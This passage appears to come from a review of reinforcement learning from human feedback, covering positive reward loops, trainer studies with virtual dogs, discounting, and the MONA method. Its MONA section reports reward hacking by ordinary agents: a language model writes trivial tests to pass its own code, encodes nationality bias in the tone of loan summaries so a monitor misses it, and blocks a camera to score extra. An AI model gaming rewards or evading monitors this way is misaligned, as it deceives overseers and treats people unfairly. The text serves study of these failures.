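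Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, give the example of a toddler who gets a sticker for using the toilet. Her parents may mean the sticker as a reward to collect, so that she comes back for more, or as a message that she did the right thing. Either way, she uses the toilet again. The two meanings lead to different behavior only when the task has several steps and the learner can return to an earlier one. Positive circuits are therefore a possible test of what trainers expect, because only a trainer who thinks of praise as a reward to collect has a reason to avoid creating one.

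### Dogs in a garden

Ho and his coauthors ran this test with a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles. The dog starts in the bottom left corner, and its house is in the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are a garden. The trainer has to teach the dog to reach the house by the path, which takes two steps up, then two steps right.

In the first experiment, 39 people each judged all 24 possible single moves on the grid. A different dog made each move. The participants set a slider anywhere between a mild shock (−1) and treats (+1), with scolding at −0.5, doing nothing at 0 and praise at +0.5.

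The researchers then added up each person's answers along a loop of six steps. The dog walks up, up and right along the path, then down into the garden, down again, and left to where it started. Four of these steps look correct, including the one that leaves the garden, and two look wrong. The loop's total was +1.20 on average and positive for 36 of the 39 people. When asked, 35 of the 39 also said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

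In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) analyzed the same data further and added new experiments. They computed the return-maximizing policy for each person's feedback at γ = 0.99, and 38 of the 39 policies looped. They also found two common styles of feedback. Fifteen people praised correct moves and punished wrong ones, while another 16 praised any step onto a path tile, even one that led away from the house. This second style, which the researchers call state training, creates the shortest loops, because the dog can step back and forth on the path and earn praise both ways. Eleven of the 16 had mentioned the house when they described the goal beforehand, so most of them had understood the task.

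Whether people gave physical or verbal feedback made no detectable difference. In a repeat with 80 people, half had a slider with only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half had one with only words. Positive circuits appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people with the physical slider and 35 of the 40 with the verbal one.

### Trainers who watch the loop happen

Because those moves came one at a time from different dogs, no participant saw a dog walk in circles. In the next experiment, 37 people trained a single dog for eight simulated days. The researchers had fixed its moves in advance so that it seemed to improve. It walked the correct route on days six and seven, and on day eight it walked the six-step loop. The loop still received +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 people gave it a positive total.

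In a longer version, 41 people watched the dog behave perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. The average total was then +0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. People were slowly reducing their praise, but they still gave roughly 0.4 for a correct step along the way.

The last set of studies used learners that responded to feedback. In each of three studies, 180 people each trained one of six kinds of learner, with 30 people per kind. Four kinds tried to maximize their return, either by planning with a map of the yard or by trial and error. The other two tried to infer which behavior the trainer wanted. Training lasted ten days of at most ten steps each, and a day ended early if the learner reached the house.

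By the end, all the learners generally stayed on the path, but only those that inferred the trainer's wishes reliably went into the house. The return-maximizing learners tended to stay on the path and collect praise. In the first study, the learners that planned ahead reached the house less often than those that learned by trial and error, so being better at maximizing return made a learner harder to teach.

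Ho and colleagues also simulated trainers who gave a large reward for entering the house from the path, punished steps backward or into the garden, and gave nothing for the steps in between. These trainers eventually taught the task to all six kinds of learner, including the return-maximizing ones.

The human trainers did not move toward this pattern. Their praise for the three correct steps before the house declined slightly over the ten days, but no faster when the learner was exploiting it. In the first study, trainers even gave slightly more praise to the learners that planned ahead than to the trial-and-error learners. The third study replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet, and people again did not reduce their praise when learners exploited that praise.

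This seems to conflict with Knox and Stone's maze experiment, where trainers became harsher at high γ, but the comparison above covers only praise for correct steps. A trainer can also break a loop by punishing steps backward, and some participants may have tried this.

The studies show that people's feedback is much better suited to a learner that infers the lesson than to one that adds up praise. They are weaker evidence about what people intend. Randløv and Alstrøm meant their bonus as a reward for the agent riding the bicycle to maximize, and they created a loop anyway. Ho and colleagues call such loops a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning. A trainer could therefore mean praise as a reward to be added up and fail to notice the loop, or see the learner circling without realizing that the praise caused it.

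Other evidence for the message reading doesn't depend on loops. *Punishment*, a study of how people influence one another, found that people expect a punishment that sends a message without causing the offender any loss to work as well as one that causes a loss.

### How a learner can infer the lesson

The learners that inferred the trainer's wishes used Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each hypothesis as evidence arrives. Here a hypothesis is a complete policy that the trainer might want. One version started by treating all 2,592 possible policies on the grid as equally likely. After feedback f on an action, it multiplied the odds that this action is the correct one in that state by

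e^(2f).

A full reward of +1 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, a scolding of −0.5 multiplies them by about 0.37, and doing nothing leaves them unchanged.

In the corridor from earlier, a step forward earns +1 and a step back earns −0.5. If this learner steps back and forth in front of the goal, each round raises the estimated odds that forward is correct and lowers the odds for back. A long-horizon agent would keep looping, but this learner's estimates increasingly favor walking to the goal, because praise for a later step never counts in favor of the earlier step that made it possible.

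An agent with γ = 0 also ignores later praise, and Ho and colleagues note that the two readings coincide when the learner gives little weight to future feedback. So the first and fourth views often lead to the same behavior for avoiding loops. But the myopic agent stores a predicted reward for each action, while the inferring learner stores beliefs about the trainer's plan, which could also guide it where the trainer has given no feedback.

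### Praise as a comparison with current behavior

MacGlashan and his coauthors read feedback in another way. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, they treat it as a comment on how much better or worse an action is than what the agent currently does. The exact version of this quantity is called the advantage. Let V(s) be the return from state s if the agent follows its current policy, and let Q(s, a) be the return if it first takes action a and then follows that policy. The advantage is

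A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

These returns count the reward that defines the task in the trainer's mind, such as −1 for each step before the goal, rather than key presses.

MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's feedback depends on the learner's current behavior. In their experiment, people trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. Some first watched two runs by a "bad" dog that walked straight through the forbidden cells, some by an "alright" dog that took a safe detour, and some by a "good" dog that took the shortest safe route. In the third run, every dog took the detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, average feedback on the first step of that run was +9.8 from people who had watched the bad dog, −18.3 from those who had watched the alright dog and −10.8 from those who had watched the good dog.

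These averages match the advantage only roughly. For a dog that always takes the detour, the first step of the detour has an advantage of exactly 0, yet that group gave the lowest average.

The reading also requires trainers to know how the agent currently behaves. This part of the assumption is plausible, because in the eight-day dog experiment, people's daily ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true probability of choosing well.

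COACH, the learning program based on this idea, uses each key press to change the policy directly, without a reward model. Praise makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence leaves the policy unchanged. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a later version in which feedback is −1, 0 or +1 and only sets the direction of the change.

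### Adding up advantages around a loop

If an agent did add up exact advantages, it could not be misled into a loop. When moves are predictable, Q(s₀, a₀) = r₀ + γV(s₁), where r₀ is the trainer's true reward for the step. The advantage of the step is therefore r₀ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀), which is the true reward plus Ng, Harada and Russell's bonus with V as the potential. For γ below 1, those bonuses add up to −V(s₀) along an endless path, so the discounted advantages add up to

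(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) − V(s₀).

This is the path's true return minus the value of the current policy at the start.

An endless loop therefore has a positive total only if, by the trainer's standard, looping is better than what the agent does now. Suppose that standard is −1 for each step before the goal, with γ = 0.99. Looping forever then has a true return of −100, the lowest possible. The loop's advantages therefore add up to at most 0, and they reach 0 only if the current policy never reaches the goal either.

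### Why stored praise can still form a circuit

The derivation holds for one fixed policy, but a trainer praises an agent that keeps changing. A reward model combines praise from different stages of training into one fixed set of rewards.

In one example, cells B and C are neighbors. The goal is one step from C, and a separate detour leads from B to the goal in six steps. The trainer's standard is −1 for each step, except the one that reaches the goal, which counts as 0. With γ = 0.9, never reaching the goal is worth −10. The trainer gives exact advantages at every stage.

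| What the agent currently does | Action judged | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| pushes the wall forever in C, takes the detour from B | finish from C | +10 |
| the same | step back from C to B | +5.3 |
| finishes from C, takes the detour from B | step forward from B to C | +3.1 |
| takes the shortest route from both cells | step back from C to B | −1.9 |
| the same | step forward from B to C | 0 |

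The trainer was right to praise the step back at the time, because B at least led somewhere, and the praise for stepping forward was right too. But if a reward model stores the first three rows and an agent plans with it at γ = 0.9, finishing from C is worth 10, while stepping back and forth between C and B is worth (5.3 + 0.9 × 3.1)/(1 − 0.81), or about 43. The agent loops, although no single judgment was mistaken. The trainer can correct the stored value of the step back only when the agent takes that step again.

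Replaying old praise can also mislead a myopic agent. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a wheeled robot, giving many quick presses of the reward key when it stayed still in front of a pink ball. They then trained it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot stayed still, and the trainer pressed the key once. The robot then drove off, because a single press was weaker than the reward it had learned to predict for staying, and so lowered that prediction below the one for driving. In COACH, by contrast, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

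### The case for keeping the reward reading

One argument for the reward reading is that people do not give exact advantages. Once a dog behaves perfectly, a correct step has an advantage of 0 and a wrong step has a negative one, so exact advantages would have given the six-step loop a negative total on the last day. It earned +0.67, even though the dog had already behaved perfectly for two days. People do reduce praise as the learner improves, as the advantage reading predicts, but not by nearly enough.

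The designer also has to turn the signal into some objective. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a designer does not know in advance which feedback scheme a trainer will use. It covers three schemes, in which the trainer gives the task's reward for each step, gives 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one, or gives the advantage.

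Whether the trainer gives advantages or the task's reward matters because COACH also passes each key press back to earlier actions. If the trainer gives exact advantages, this does no harm on average, since later advantages average 0 while the agent follows its current policy. If the trainer gives the task's reward, the original COACH acts as if γ were 1, according to Shah and colleagues, and it can settle on the wrong policy when the task has a lower γ. The horizon therefore still matters even if the feedback isn't called a reward.

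Shah and colleagues propose a version with discounting, E-COACH, and prove that it converges under all three schemes. Their proof for the second scheme assumes that an agent that always acts correctly earns 1 on every step forever. That assumption fails in an episodic task where feedback stops at the goal. In the corridor at γ = 0.99, finishing from the last cell would earn 1, while stepping back and forth would earn about 50. The proof needs a continuing task, as recommended in the second view.

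A learner that infers intent doesn't add up future praise, but it needs a model of how the trainer gives feedback, and that model may be wrong. In state training, for example, the dog may step away from the house and get +0.5 because it is still on the path. The learner described above takes this as evidence that the step was correct, repeats it, and gets praised again. If the trainer also praises the step that brings the dog back, the dog walks in a loop without planning for any future praise. A trainer who sees this can scold the backward step, and people did teach these learners successfully, but the learner's assumptions don't prevent the loop.

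A trainer's silence is just as ambiguous. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) treat feedback as communication that depends on both the trainer's teaching strategy and the behavior being taught. Suppose a reward-focused trainer responds to nine out of ten correct actions and one out of ten wrong ones. Silence is then nine times as likely after a wrong action as after a correct one. If the trainer instead punishes nine out of ten wrong actions and responds to only one in ten correct ones, silence is nine times as likely after a correct action. A learner that assumes the second strategy while its trainer uses the first will treat each ignored mistake as correct and repeat it.

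Assumptions about the goal can also be wrong. One of the inferring learners in the dog studies considered only the 398 policies that would make sense if each tile were good, bad or neutral. People trained it more slowly than the learner that considered all 2,592, even though the smaller set should help it generalize from a little feedback. Praise along the path led it to infer that the path tiles were valuable in themselves, and its trainers had to teach it that only the house was.

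## What a long horizon lets a trainer teach

Setting γ to 0 keeps an agent out of loops but makes it myopic. Knox and Stone argue that a myopic agent can learn only which steps to take, while a trainer can teach a long-horizon agent the goal of a task.

### Rewarding the route or rewarding the goal

If a trainer gives +1 for every step they approve of and −1 for every other step, the rewards encode a policy, which specifies what the robot should do in each cell but not why. If the trainer instead gives +1 when the robot reaches the water and 0 for everything else, the rewards encode a goal, and the robot has to work out the route.

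An agent can follow the first kind at γ = 0, but to use the second kind it has to carry the reward at the water back to earlier cells. In the episodic maze, the last step is then worth 1, the step before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, and the robot moves toward higher values. From the start, 19 steps away, the water is worth 0.83 at γ = 0.99, 0.15 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0016 at γ = 0.7. With perfect predictions, even 0.0016 would be enough to guide the robot to the water. But if the reward model wrongly predicted 0.001 for each push against a wall, pushing forever would be worth 0.0033 at γ = 0.7, and the robot would stay at the wall.

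Knox and Stone list several advantages of rewarding the goal. The trainer may need to give less feedback, the agent may find a better route than the trainer knows, and what the agent learns still applies when its surroundings change. If someone builds a wall across the usual route, the praised steps lead into the wall, but the agent should still go to the water. An agent benefits most if it has a map and can plan, and VI-TAMER, the program in the maze, meets both conditions. Rewarding only the goal would also avoid positive circuits, because a loop that didn't reach the water would earn nothing.

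The drawback is a slow start. The robot doesn't start learning to head for the water until it has reached it once by chance, and the trainer has to wait for that to happen.

People don't seem to train this way by default. Knox and Stone's participants described strategies closer to giving +1 for a correct step and −1 for a wrong one. A high γ lets a trainer teach a goal but doesn't ensure that they do.

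### Two tests after training

Knox and Stone tested what the robots had learned in the continuing maze, where stepping into the water led back to the start. They included only the robots that had reached the water all five times.

In the first test, each robot started from each of ten cells off the shortest route and had 100 steps to reach the water. Robots trained at higher γ succeeded more often, and 18 of the 19 trained at γ = 0.99 succeeded from all ten cells. In the second test, an obstacle sat on the shortest route, two cells below the water, and the robots again had 100 steps.

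| γ | Robots tested | Robots that got around the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.9 | number not reported | 0 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 |

At γ = 0, the robot could get stuck in two ways. Nobody had judged a move into the obstacle, so Knox and Stone set its predicted reward to 0. If the trainer had punished the other moves from that cell, 0 was the highest prediction, and the robot would push against the obstacle until time ran out. If another move ranked higher, the robot would step aside, and the praise stored for the next cell would usually send it back.

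The samples are small. Knox and Stone give no significance test for the second experiment, but Fisher's exact test on their counts gives a p-value of about 0.02 for γ = 0.99 against γ = 0.9 and about 0.05 against γ = 1, before correcting for the two comparisons. Testing only successful robots probably didn't favor γ = 0.99, because that group had the fewest robots excluded. Even with γ = 0.99, 10 of the 19 robots tested failed to get around a single obstacle.

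Knox and Stone point out another problem with the first test. Robots with different γ may have visited different cells during training, so some may already have received feedback in the cells where the test began.

Knox and Stone take success in these tests as support for the idea that agents trained at high γ learn about the goal itself, but a robot could also head for the water just to collect more praise along the route. In a continuing task, reaching the water returns the robot to the start, where it can follow the praised route again. It could therefore seek the water even if its trainer never rewarded the goal in particular.

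A small example shows that this could produce the same pattern. In a continuing task with a ten-step route, the trainer gave +1 for each correct step and ignored wrong ones. An obstacle now stops the robot after seven steps. A six-step detour leads from there to the goal and back to the start, but nobody has judged those steps. The robot can take the detour on every lap, earning 7 in 13 steps, or step back and forth in front of the obstacle, earning 1 every two steps.

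| γ | Return from taking the detour | Return from stepping back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 52.2 | 49.7 |

The robot gets around the obstacle at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.9, although its trainer praised only steps. If the detour took eight steps instead of six, the robot would stay at the obstacle even at γ = 0.99, which may partly explain why half of the best group failed. Running the same reward models with the water as an absorbing state could separate the two explanations. Only robots whose trainers had rewarded the goal itself heavily enough would still go to the water.

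The tests are decent evidence that a long-horizon agent copes better with situations its trainer never covered, but weaker evidence that trainers had communicated a goal. Neither test measured whether an agent can find a better policy than its trainer had in mind. Knox and Stone wrote in 2013 that knowledge of the goal leads agents to such policies, but in their 2014 article they wrote only that it has the potential to.

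### Giving up the horizon on purpose

Some researchers see a risk in an agent that goes beyond its trainer's ideas. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, discusses reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. It focuses mainly on multi-step reward hacking, where the high return depends on two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone. A person judging each step may see nothing wrong with any of them.

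Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), changes where the agent's foresight comes from. MONA keeps the immediate reward but replaces the value of the next state, which an ordinary agent learns from what happens later, with a number from an overseer:

value of an action = immediate reward + approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on people's judgments or another AI system. The agent picks the action with the highest sum, as if γ were 0, but it can still carry out a long plan if the overseer approves of each step.

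Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent acts optimally if the approval equals the future return an optimal policy would get. If the approval equals the future return an expert would get, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better than the expert because it chooses the best next step instead of copying the expert's.

TAMER divides the work in much the same way, since it assumes that a trainer's key press already reflects an action's consequences. Farquhar and colleagues cite Knox and Stone's 2012 paper as earlier work on optimizing human feedback myopically. But Knox and Stone recommended a myopic agent because a long-horizon one failed to finish its task, while Farquhar and colleagues worry about long-horizon agents that succeed in ways nobody understands.

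### Three environments built to tempt the agent

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first two, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted toward the first step.

In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but ignored whether they covered the problem. The reward increased with each test the code passed and decreased slightly with each character of code. Because the model could already program well, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it.

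After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agents earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

The second environment was a loan decision. The model summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only that summary to accept or reject the loan. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A right answer scored +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

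The MONA agents scored about 0.4, the best possible without using nationality. The ordinary agents scored higher without triggering the monitor. They had learned to describe the same finances more harshly for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to use that tone when deciding. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary agents' performance dropped sharply, but the MONA agents' did not.

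The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the intended behavior is to push in one box. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up by an independent researcher, reports the rates from Farquhar and colleagues' released data. The ordinary agents hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agents never hacked the reward and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. Heath checked the published data without training new agents, so this isn't an independent replication.

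Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA to an agent that already hacked every time, and the agent unlearned the habit. So MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the exploit.

Another environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, gave no clear result. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but went back to competing, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

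### What the short horizon cost

The training reward that MONA gives up in these environments came from cheating, but MONA can also do worse at the task itself when the approval is poor. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval and varied how many steps ahead the agent planned. With large errors, the fully myopic agent often failed at the task. The agent needed a longer horizon to do well, both with large errors and with no approval at all. If the horizon grew too long, the agent began cheating by blocking the camera.

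There was often a range in between where the agent behaved as intended, much as some moderate values of γ work in the corridor. The range was wider when the agent needed more boxes to block the camera. But a designer who doesn't know which hacks exist can't tell where the range ends.

MONA's largest potential drawback is that it could keep an agent from finding good strategies its overseer would not approve in advance. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would be unlikely to find a move like the one the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Their experiments could not measure this drawback, because in all three environments the strategy that went beyond the overseer's judgment was a bad one. In the blocked maze, by contrast, the trainer wanted the agent to take a detour that no trainer had taught it.

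The choice therefore depends on which signal is more reliable. Whether a robot has reached the water is easy to check, so there is little danger in letting it find its own way. A program's score on tests it wrote is easy to fake, so a person who can judge the tests is a better guide. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for later systems whose strategies people might not be able to evaluate. In 2025, they did not recommend it for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still notice and correct those systems' reward hacks.

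### How these exploits differ from a loop

Each lap of a positive circuit leaves the world as it was, and anyone watching can see the robot going in circles. In a multi-step hack, the first move may earn almost nothing. For example, the agent loses 0.01 in reward for each step it takes to park a box in front of the camera, but the box increases its later reward by changing how the environment scores its next actions.

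This difference limits which remedies carry over. The coding and loan tasks always last two steps, so the agent can't repeat steps or prolong the episode, and subtracting a constant from every reward would not change which policy is best. Restarting the task and crediting later reward to earlier steps would not reduce the reward the agent gets from easy tests. Camera Dropbox is closer to the maze because in both, the agent gains by avoiding the event that ends the episode.

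A myopic agent has no incentive for either kind of exploit, but it can still use single-step hacks. In the coding task, it could write code that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer, and MONA doesn't protect against that. It also still has a reason to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is. And it could stumble on a longer hack if the first step looked good on its own, though Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than planning one.

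### Approval that looks at results

MONA's protection also depends on the overseer predicting whether a step will help, without seeing what it led to. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on outcomes in the loan task, giving each summary to a frozen copy of the model and using the reward for the copy's decision as the approval. The agents soon learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model, so nationality affected the decisions again. If the overseer went further and computed the approval from the agent's own later rewards, MONA would become ordinary reinforcement learning.

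Such predictions take a lot of resources, so a designer would want to train a model to make them. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox. One simple classifier estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behavior, another estimated the chance that it belonged to the hack, and the approval was the difference between the two. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval.

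Heath's runs used between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings were run only once. The low success rate may come from too little training. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that can barely push a box into the hole has little chance of learning to block the camera first.

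## Whether a long horizon works when the agent cannot plan over every state

The robots that found a way around the obstacle had trained in a maze of 30 cells, where their program, VI-TAMER, could update the value of every cell about 40 times during each step. In most tasks a program can't do this, either because there are too many states to update between steps or because, as in the mountain car, positions and speeds vary smoothly. The agent can then plan for only some of the states, and treating the task as continuing may not be enough to make a long horizon work.

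### Updating the nearby states first

Many learning algorithms mostly update states close to the agent's current one, which Knox and Stone call locally biased updates. Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), two standard methods, learn from the steps the agent takes, while Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible futures from the current state. This bias usually makes sense, because an agent tends to visit the parts of a task that matter and can ignore much of the rest.

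Knox and Stone wrote a second program, aVI-TAMER, to see how the bias combines with human praise. It learns a reward model from key presses the same way VI-TAMER does, but it replaces the sweeps with imagined walks of 40 steps from the robot's current cell. Near that cell, the walks try every move, then favor the moves that have looked good so far. Farther out, they follow the highest current values. The program updates the value of each move along the walk. It keeps these values but restarts the search at every real step, because the trainer may have changed the reward model.

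Knox and Stone suspect that local updates and generous trainers worsen each other's effects. Every value starts at 0. Because people mostly praise, an update usually raises a value above 0, so the states with the most updates look best. The agent returns to them and updates them even more.

Suppose the robot has a loop of praised cells worth 0.5 per step at γ = 0.99, and next to the loop lies a cell that nobody has judged. Staying on the loop is worth 50. Full sweeps would also give the neighboring cell a high value, because the robot could step in and come straight back. The robot would miss two steps of praise on that detour, which is worth 0.99² × 50, or 49, so staying is better by only 1. If no update has reached the neighboring cell, its value is still 0, and staying looks better by 50. The imagined walks in aVI-TAMER do reach the nearest cells, so the drop in value lies a few steps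 farther out.

Full sweeps also carry the value of praise backward through the goal. In the continuing maze, reaching the water returns the robot to the start, so praise near the start raises the value of the cells around the water, even if the robot has never visited them. Local updates can't do this until a walk reaches the water.

The trainer can't fill the gap, because people only judge what the robot does. If the robot never comes near the water, the trainer can't praise the steps that lead into it, and without that praise the robot won't find the water attractive.

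To check this account, Knox and Stone replayed four logs of people training robots that used full sweeps, giving both programs the same steps and key presses. They stopped each replay as soon as the reward model made the shortest route the best one. By then, aVI-TAMER had never updated many cells far from the robot's path, so their values were still 0. The replays gave it 1,000 walks per step, far more than it managed in live training, so extra computing alone did not get it to those cells.

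### The maze with local updates

Knox and Stone then had people train both programs at γ = 0.99 in the same maze. They recruited 26 people for each of three groups and kept 22 who trained VI-TAMER in the continuing maze, 19 who trained aVI-TAMER there, and 18 who trained aVI-TAMER in the episodic maze. Sessions ended after ten trips to the water or 450 steps.

In the continuing maze, robots with full sweeps first reached the water after 93 steps on average (median 70), while robots with local updates took 272 (median 250), a statistically significant difference (p < 0.0001). At 0.8 seconds per step, that is a little over one minute compared with more than three and a half, in a session of at most six minutes. Robots with local updates also finished fewer trips (p = 0.0016) and completed all ten less often (p = 0.0001).

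VI-TAMER made 4,800 updates per step, while aVI-TAMER made a median of 589 in the continuing maze, because it ran in trainers' web browsers and was limited by the speed of their computers. Knox and Stone doubt that this difference matters much. With four moves in each cell, looking one step farther ahead in every direction takes about four times as many updates, so even sixteen times as many would add less than two steps to the part of the search that tries every move. Their argument about how far the search reaches is convincing, and the replays support it. But the live comparison changed both the number of updates and which states were updated, so it can't show exactly how much each contributed.

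With local updates, the continuing version no longer had a clear advantage. Knox and Stone compared the two groups of aVI-TAMER trainers (19 and 18 people) on the same three measures and found no significant difference (all p > 0.49). With groups of this size, they could have missed a moderate difference between the versions, but not one as large as they had found with full sweeps.

Two smaller signs still favored the continuing maze. In the episodic maze, trainers who gave more praise relative to punishment had less successful robots (correlation −0.50, p = 0.035), but there was no significant correlation in the continuing maze (0.19, p = 0.45). Robots in the continuing maze also relapsed less often. Among robots that completed a trip by the shortest route within their first five trips, 4 of 11 in the continuing maze and 7 of 9 in the episodic maze later slipped back to a longer route. This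 difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.0923) and is based on 20 robots. Knox and Stone suspect that people give more praise after a perfect trip, and that in the episodic maze this extra praise makes it more attractive to stay away from the water.

Knox and Stone guess that those advantages don't show up in overall performance because trainers in the episodic maze can discover a compensating advantage, which is that punishing every step drives the robot to the water.

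### The mountain car as a continuing task

The maze experiment leaves open whether local updates cause trouble only because the trainer never gets to judge the far side of the maze. The mountain car experiment partly tests this, because its 19 reward models learned from people who had watched many complete drives to the top and given feedback along the whole route.

The agents in this experiment used a version of Sarsa(λ). They looked no more than three steps ahead and updated values only for the moves they made. At first they took a random action on 10% of steps, and this share shrank after every episode.

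The continuing cars' lead over the episodic ones grew from only about 5 steps per episode at γ = 0.3 to 153 at γ = 0.99, and it was significant at every γ from 0.3 up. So the continuing version can help an agent with local updates, at least when its reward model covers the whole route and the agent sometimes acts at random.

A long horizon was not the best choice. In both versions, performance peaked at γ = 0.7, then fell as γ rose and was especially poor above 0.9. Even the peak was only 8.4 steps per episode better than γ = 0, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.246). Still, the moderate horizon's match with full myopia is notable because all 19 people had trained a myopic car.

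Local updates may not be the only reason the cars failed at high γ. As in the ten-step corridor, the models may have predicted more reward per step for rocking in the valley than for the route through the goal. In that case, even a perfect planner would loop. Knox and Stone didn't run a planner with full sweeps on these models, so their experiment can't separate the effects of poor search from those of poor rewards.

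### A pit that is closer than the goal

In their last experiment, Knox and Stone put a failure state, a black pit, closer to the start than the water. This represented tasks in which failing is quicker than succeeding, such as driving somewhere without crashing. Reaching either the pit or the water ended the episode in the episodic version and returned the agent to the start in the continuing version.

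With the pit added, constant punishment is no longer an easy way to train an episodic robot, because it drives the robot to the nearer ending. Knox and Stone therefore expected the continuing version to outperform the episodic one by more than before.

All robots had γ = 0.99, and people trained all four combinations of program and maze version. After some people were excluded, 15 had trained VI-TAMER in the continuing maze and 16 in the episodic one, and 14 had trained aVI-TAMER in each. Training always lasted 450 steps, so the best trainers could complete more than ten trips.

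The table gives the p-values for the four comparisons, with the better group named first.

| Comparison | Reached the water ten times | Trips finished | Steps to the first trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sweeps: continuing over episodic | < 0.0001 | 0.0022 | 0.0128 |
| Continuing: full sweeps over local updates | 0.2635 | 0.0574 | 0.0257 |
| Episodic: local updates over full sweeps | 0.0365 | 0.0615 | 0.5222 |
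| Local updates: continuing over episodic | 0.4401 | 0.5823 | 0.4593 (episodic ahead) |

Full sweeps in the continuing maze did best on every measure. Knox and Stone count five of the six tests in the first two rows as significant, but one of them has a p-value of 0.0574, so only four pass the usual 0.05 level. Because Knox and Stone assigned people to the groups at random, the first row is also the clearest evidence that the continuing version helps a robot that plans well.

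The prediction failed for robots with local updates. They did about equally well in both versions, as they had in the maze without a pit.

### Why the weaker planner did better

In the episodic maze with the pit, aVI-TAMER beat VI-TAMER, although VI-TAMER is much better at finding the policy with the highest return. Knox and Stone's explanation is that VI-TAMER did worse because of this strength. When praise forms loops, the episode ends at the water and γ = 0.99, looping often gives the highest return. An agent that plans well finds the loop and stays in it, while one that plans badly may miss it and continue to the water.

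A planner can miss a loop by underestimating its return. Suppose a loop in the last cell before the water earns 0.5 per step. If the program has counted only ten steps of that reward so far, it values the loop at about 4.8, and an extra reward of about 4.3 at the water is enough to make the robot finish. With the loop's full return counted, the extra reward would have to be 49.5. A planner that has not yet looked far ahead therefore acts as if γ were lower than it is, and unintentionally gets some of the protection of a short horizon.

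This protection is unreliable. aVI-TAMER keeps its values from step to step, so its estimate of a loop's value keeps rising as long as the robot stays near the loop. The episodic mountain car agents at γ = 1 showed the same pattern over a longer time, performing well at first before their performance collapsed. A faster computer would also shorten the delay, so the same trainer could fail after switching to one.

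The evidence for the reversal is also thin. Only one of its three tests is significant at the 0.05 level, and the table contains twelve tests. The pit may also have helped the robots with local updates in another way. Knox and Stone note that these robots did better overall than in the maze without a pit, and suggest that the pit served as a halfway goal. A robot that went there early collected feedback on cells it would otherwise not have visited, which could help it find the water. They hesitate to draw strong conclusions because the two experiments used different people.

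### Optimistic starting values and the trainer's patience

If unvisited states look bad because their values start at 0, a designer could start those values higher. Reinforcement learning researchers often do this to make an agent explore. An agent that expects a high reward everywhere tries each option until experience lowers its expectations.

In 2013, Knox and Stone ruled out thorough exploration for complex tasks. It includes many actions that the trainer has already punished or would punish, so the agent would seem unresponsive. They expected this to frustrate, exhaust and confuse the trainer, and to lose the fast early learning that makes human training attractive.

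In the maze, suppose every predicted reward began at 1, the value of one key press, and the moves the robot already knows earn 0.5. Each update moves a prediction a fifth of the way to the new signal, so the prediction for an untried move would drop below 0.5 after two punishments or four tries with no feedback. With four moves in each of 30 cells, trying them all that many times could take between 240 and 480 steps, and the whole session lasts 450.

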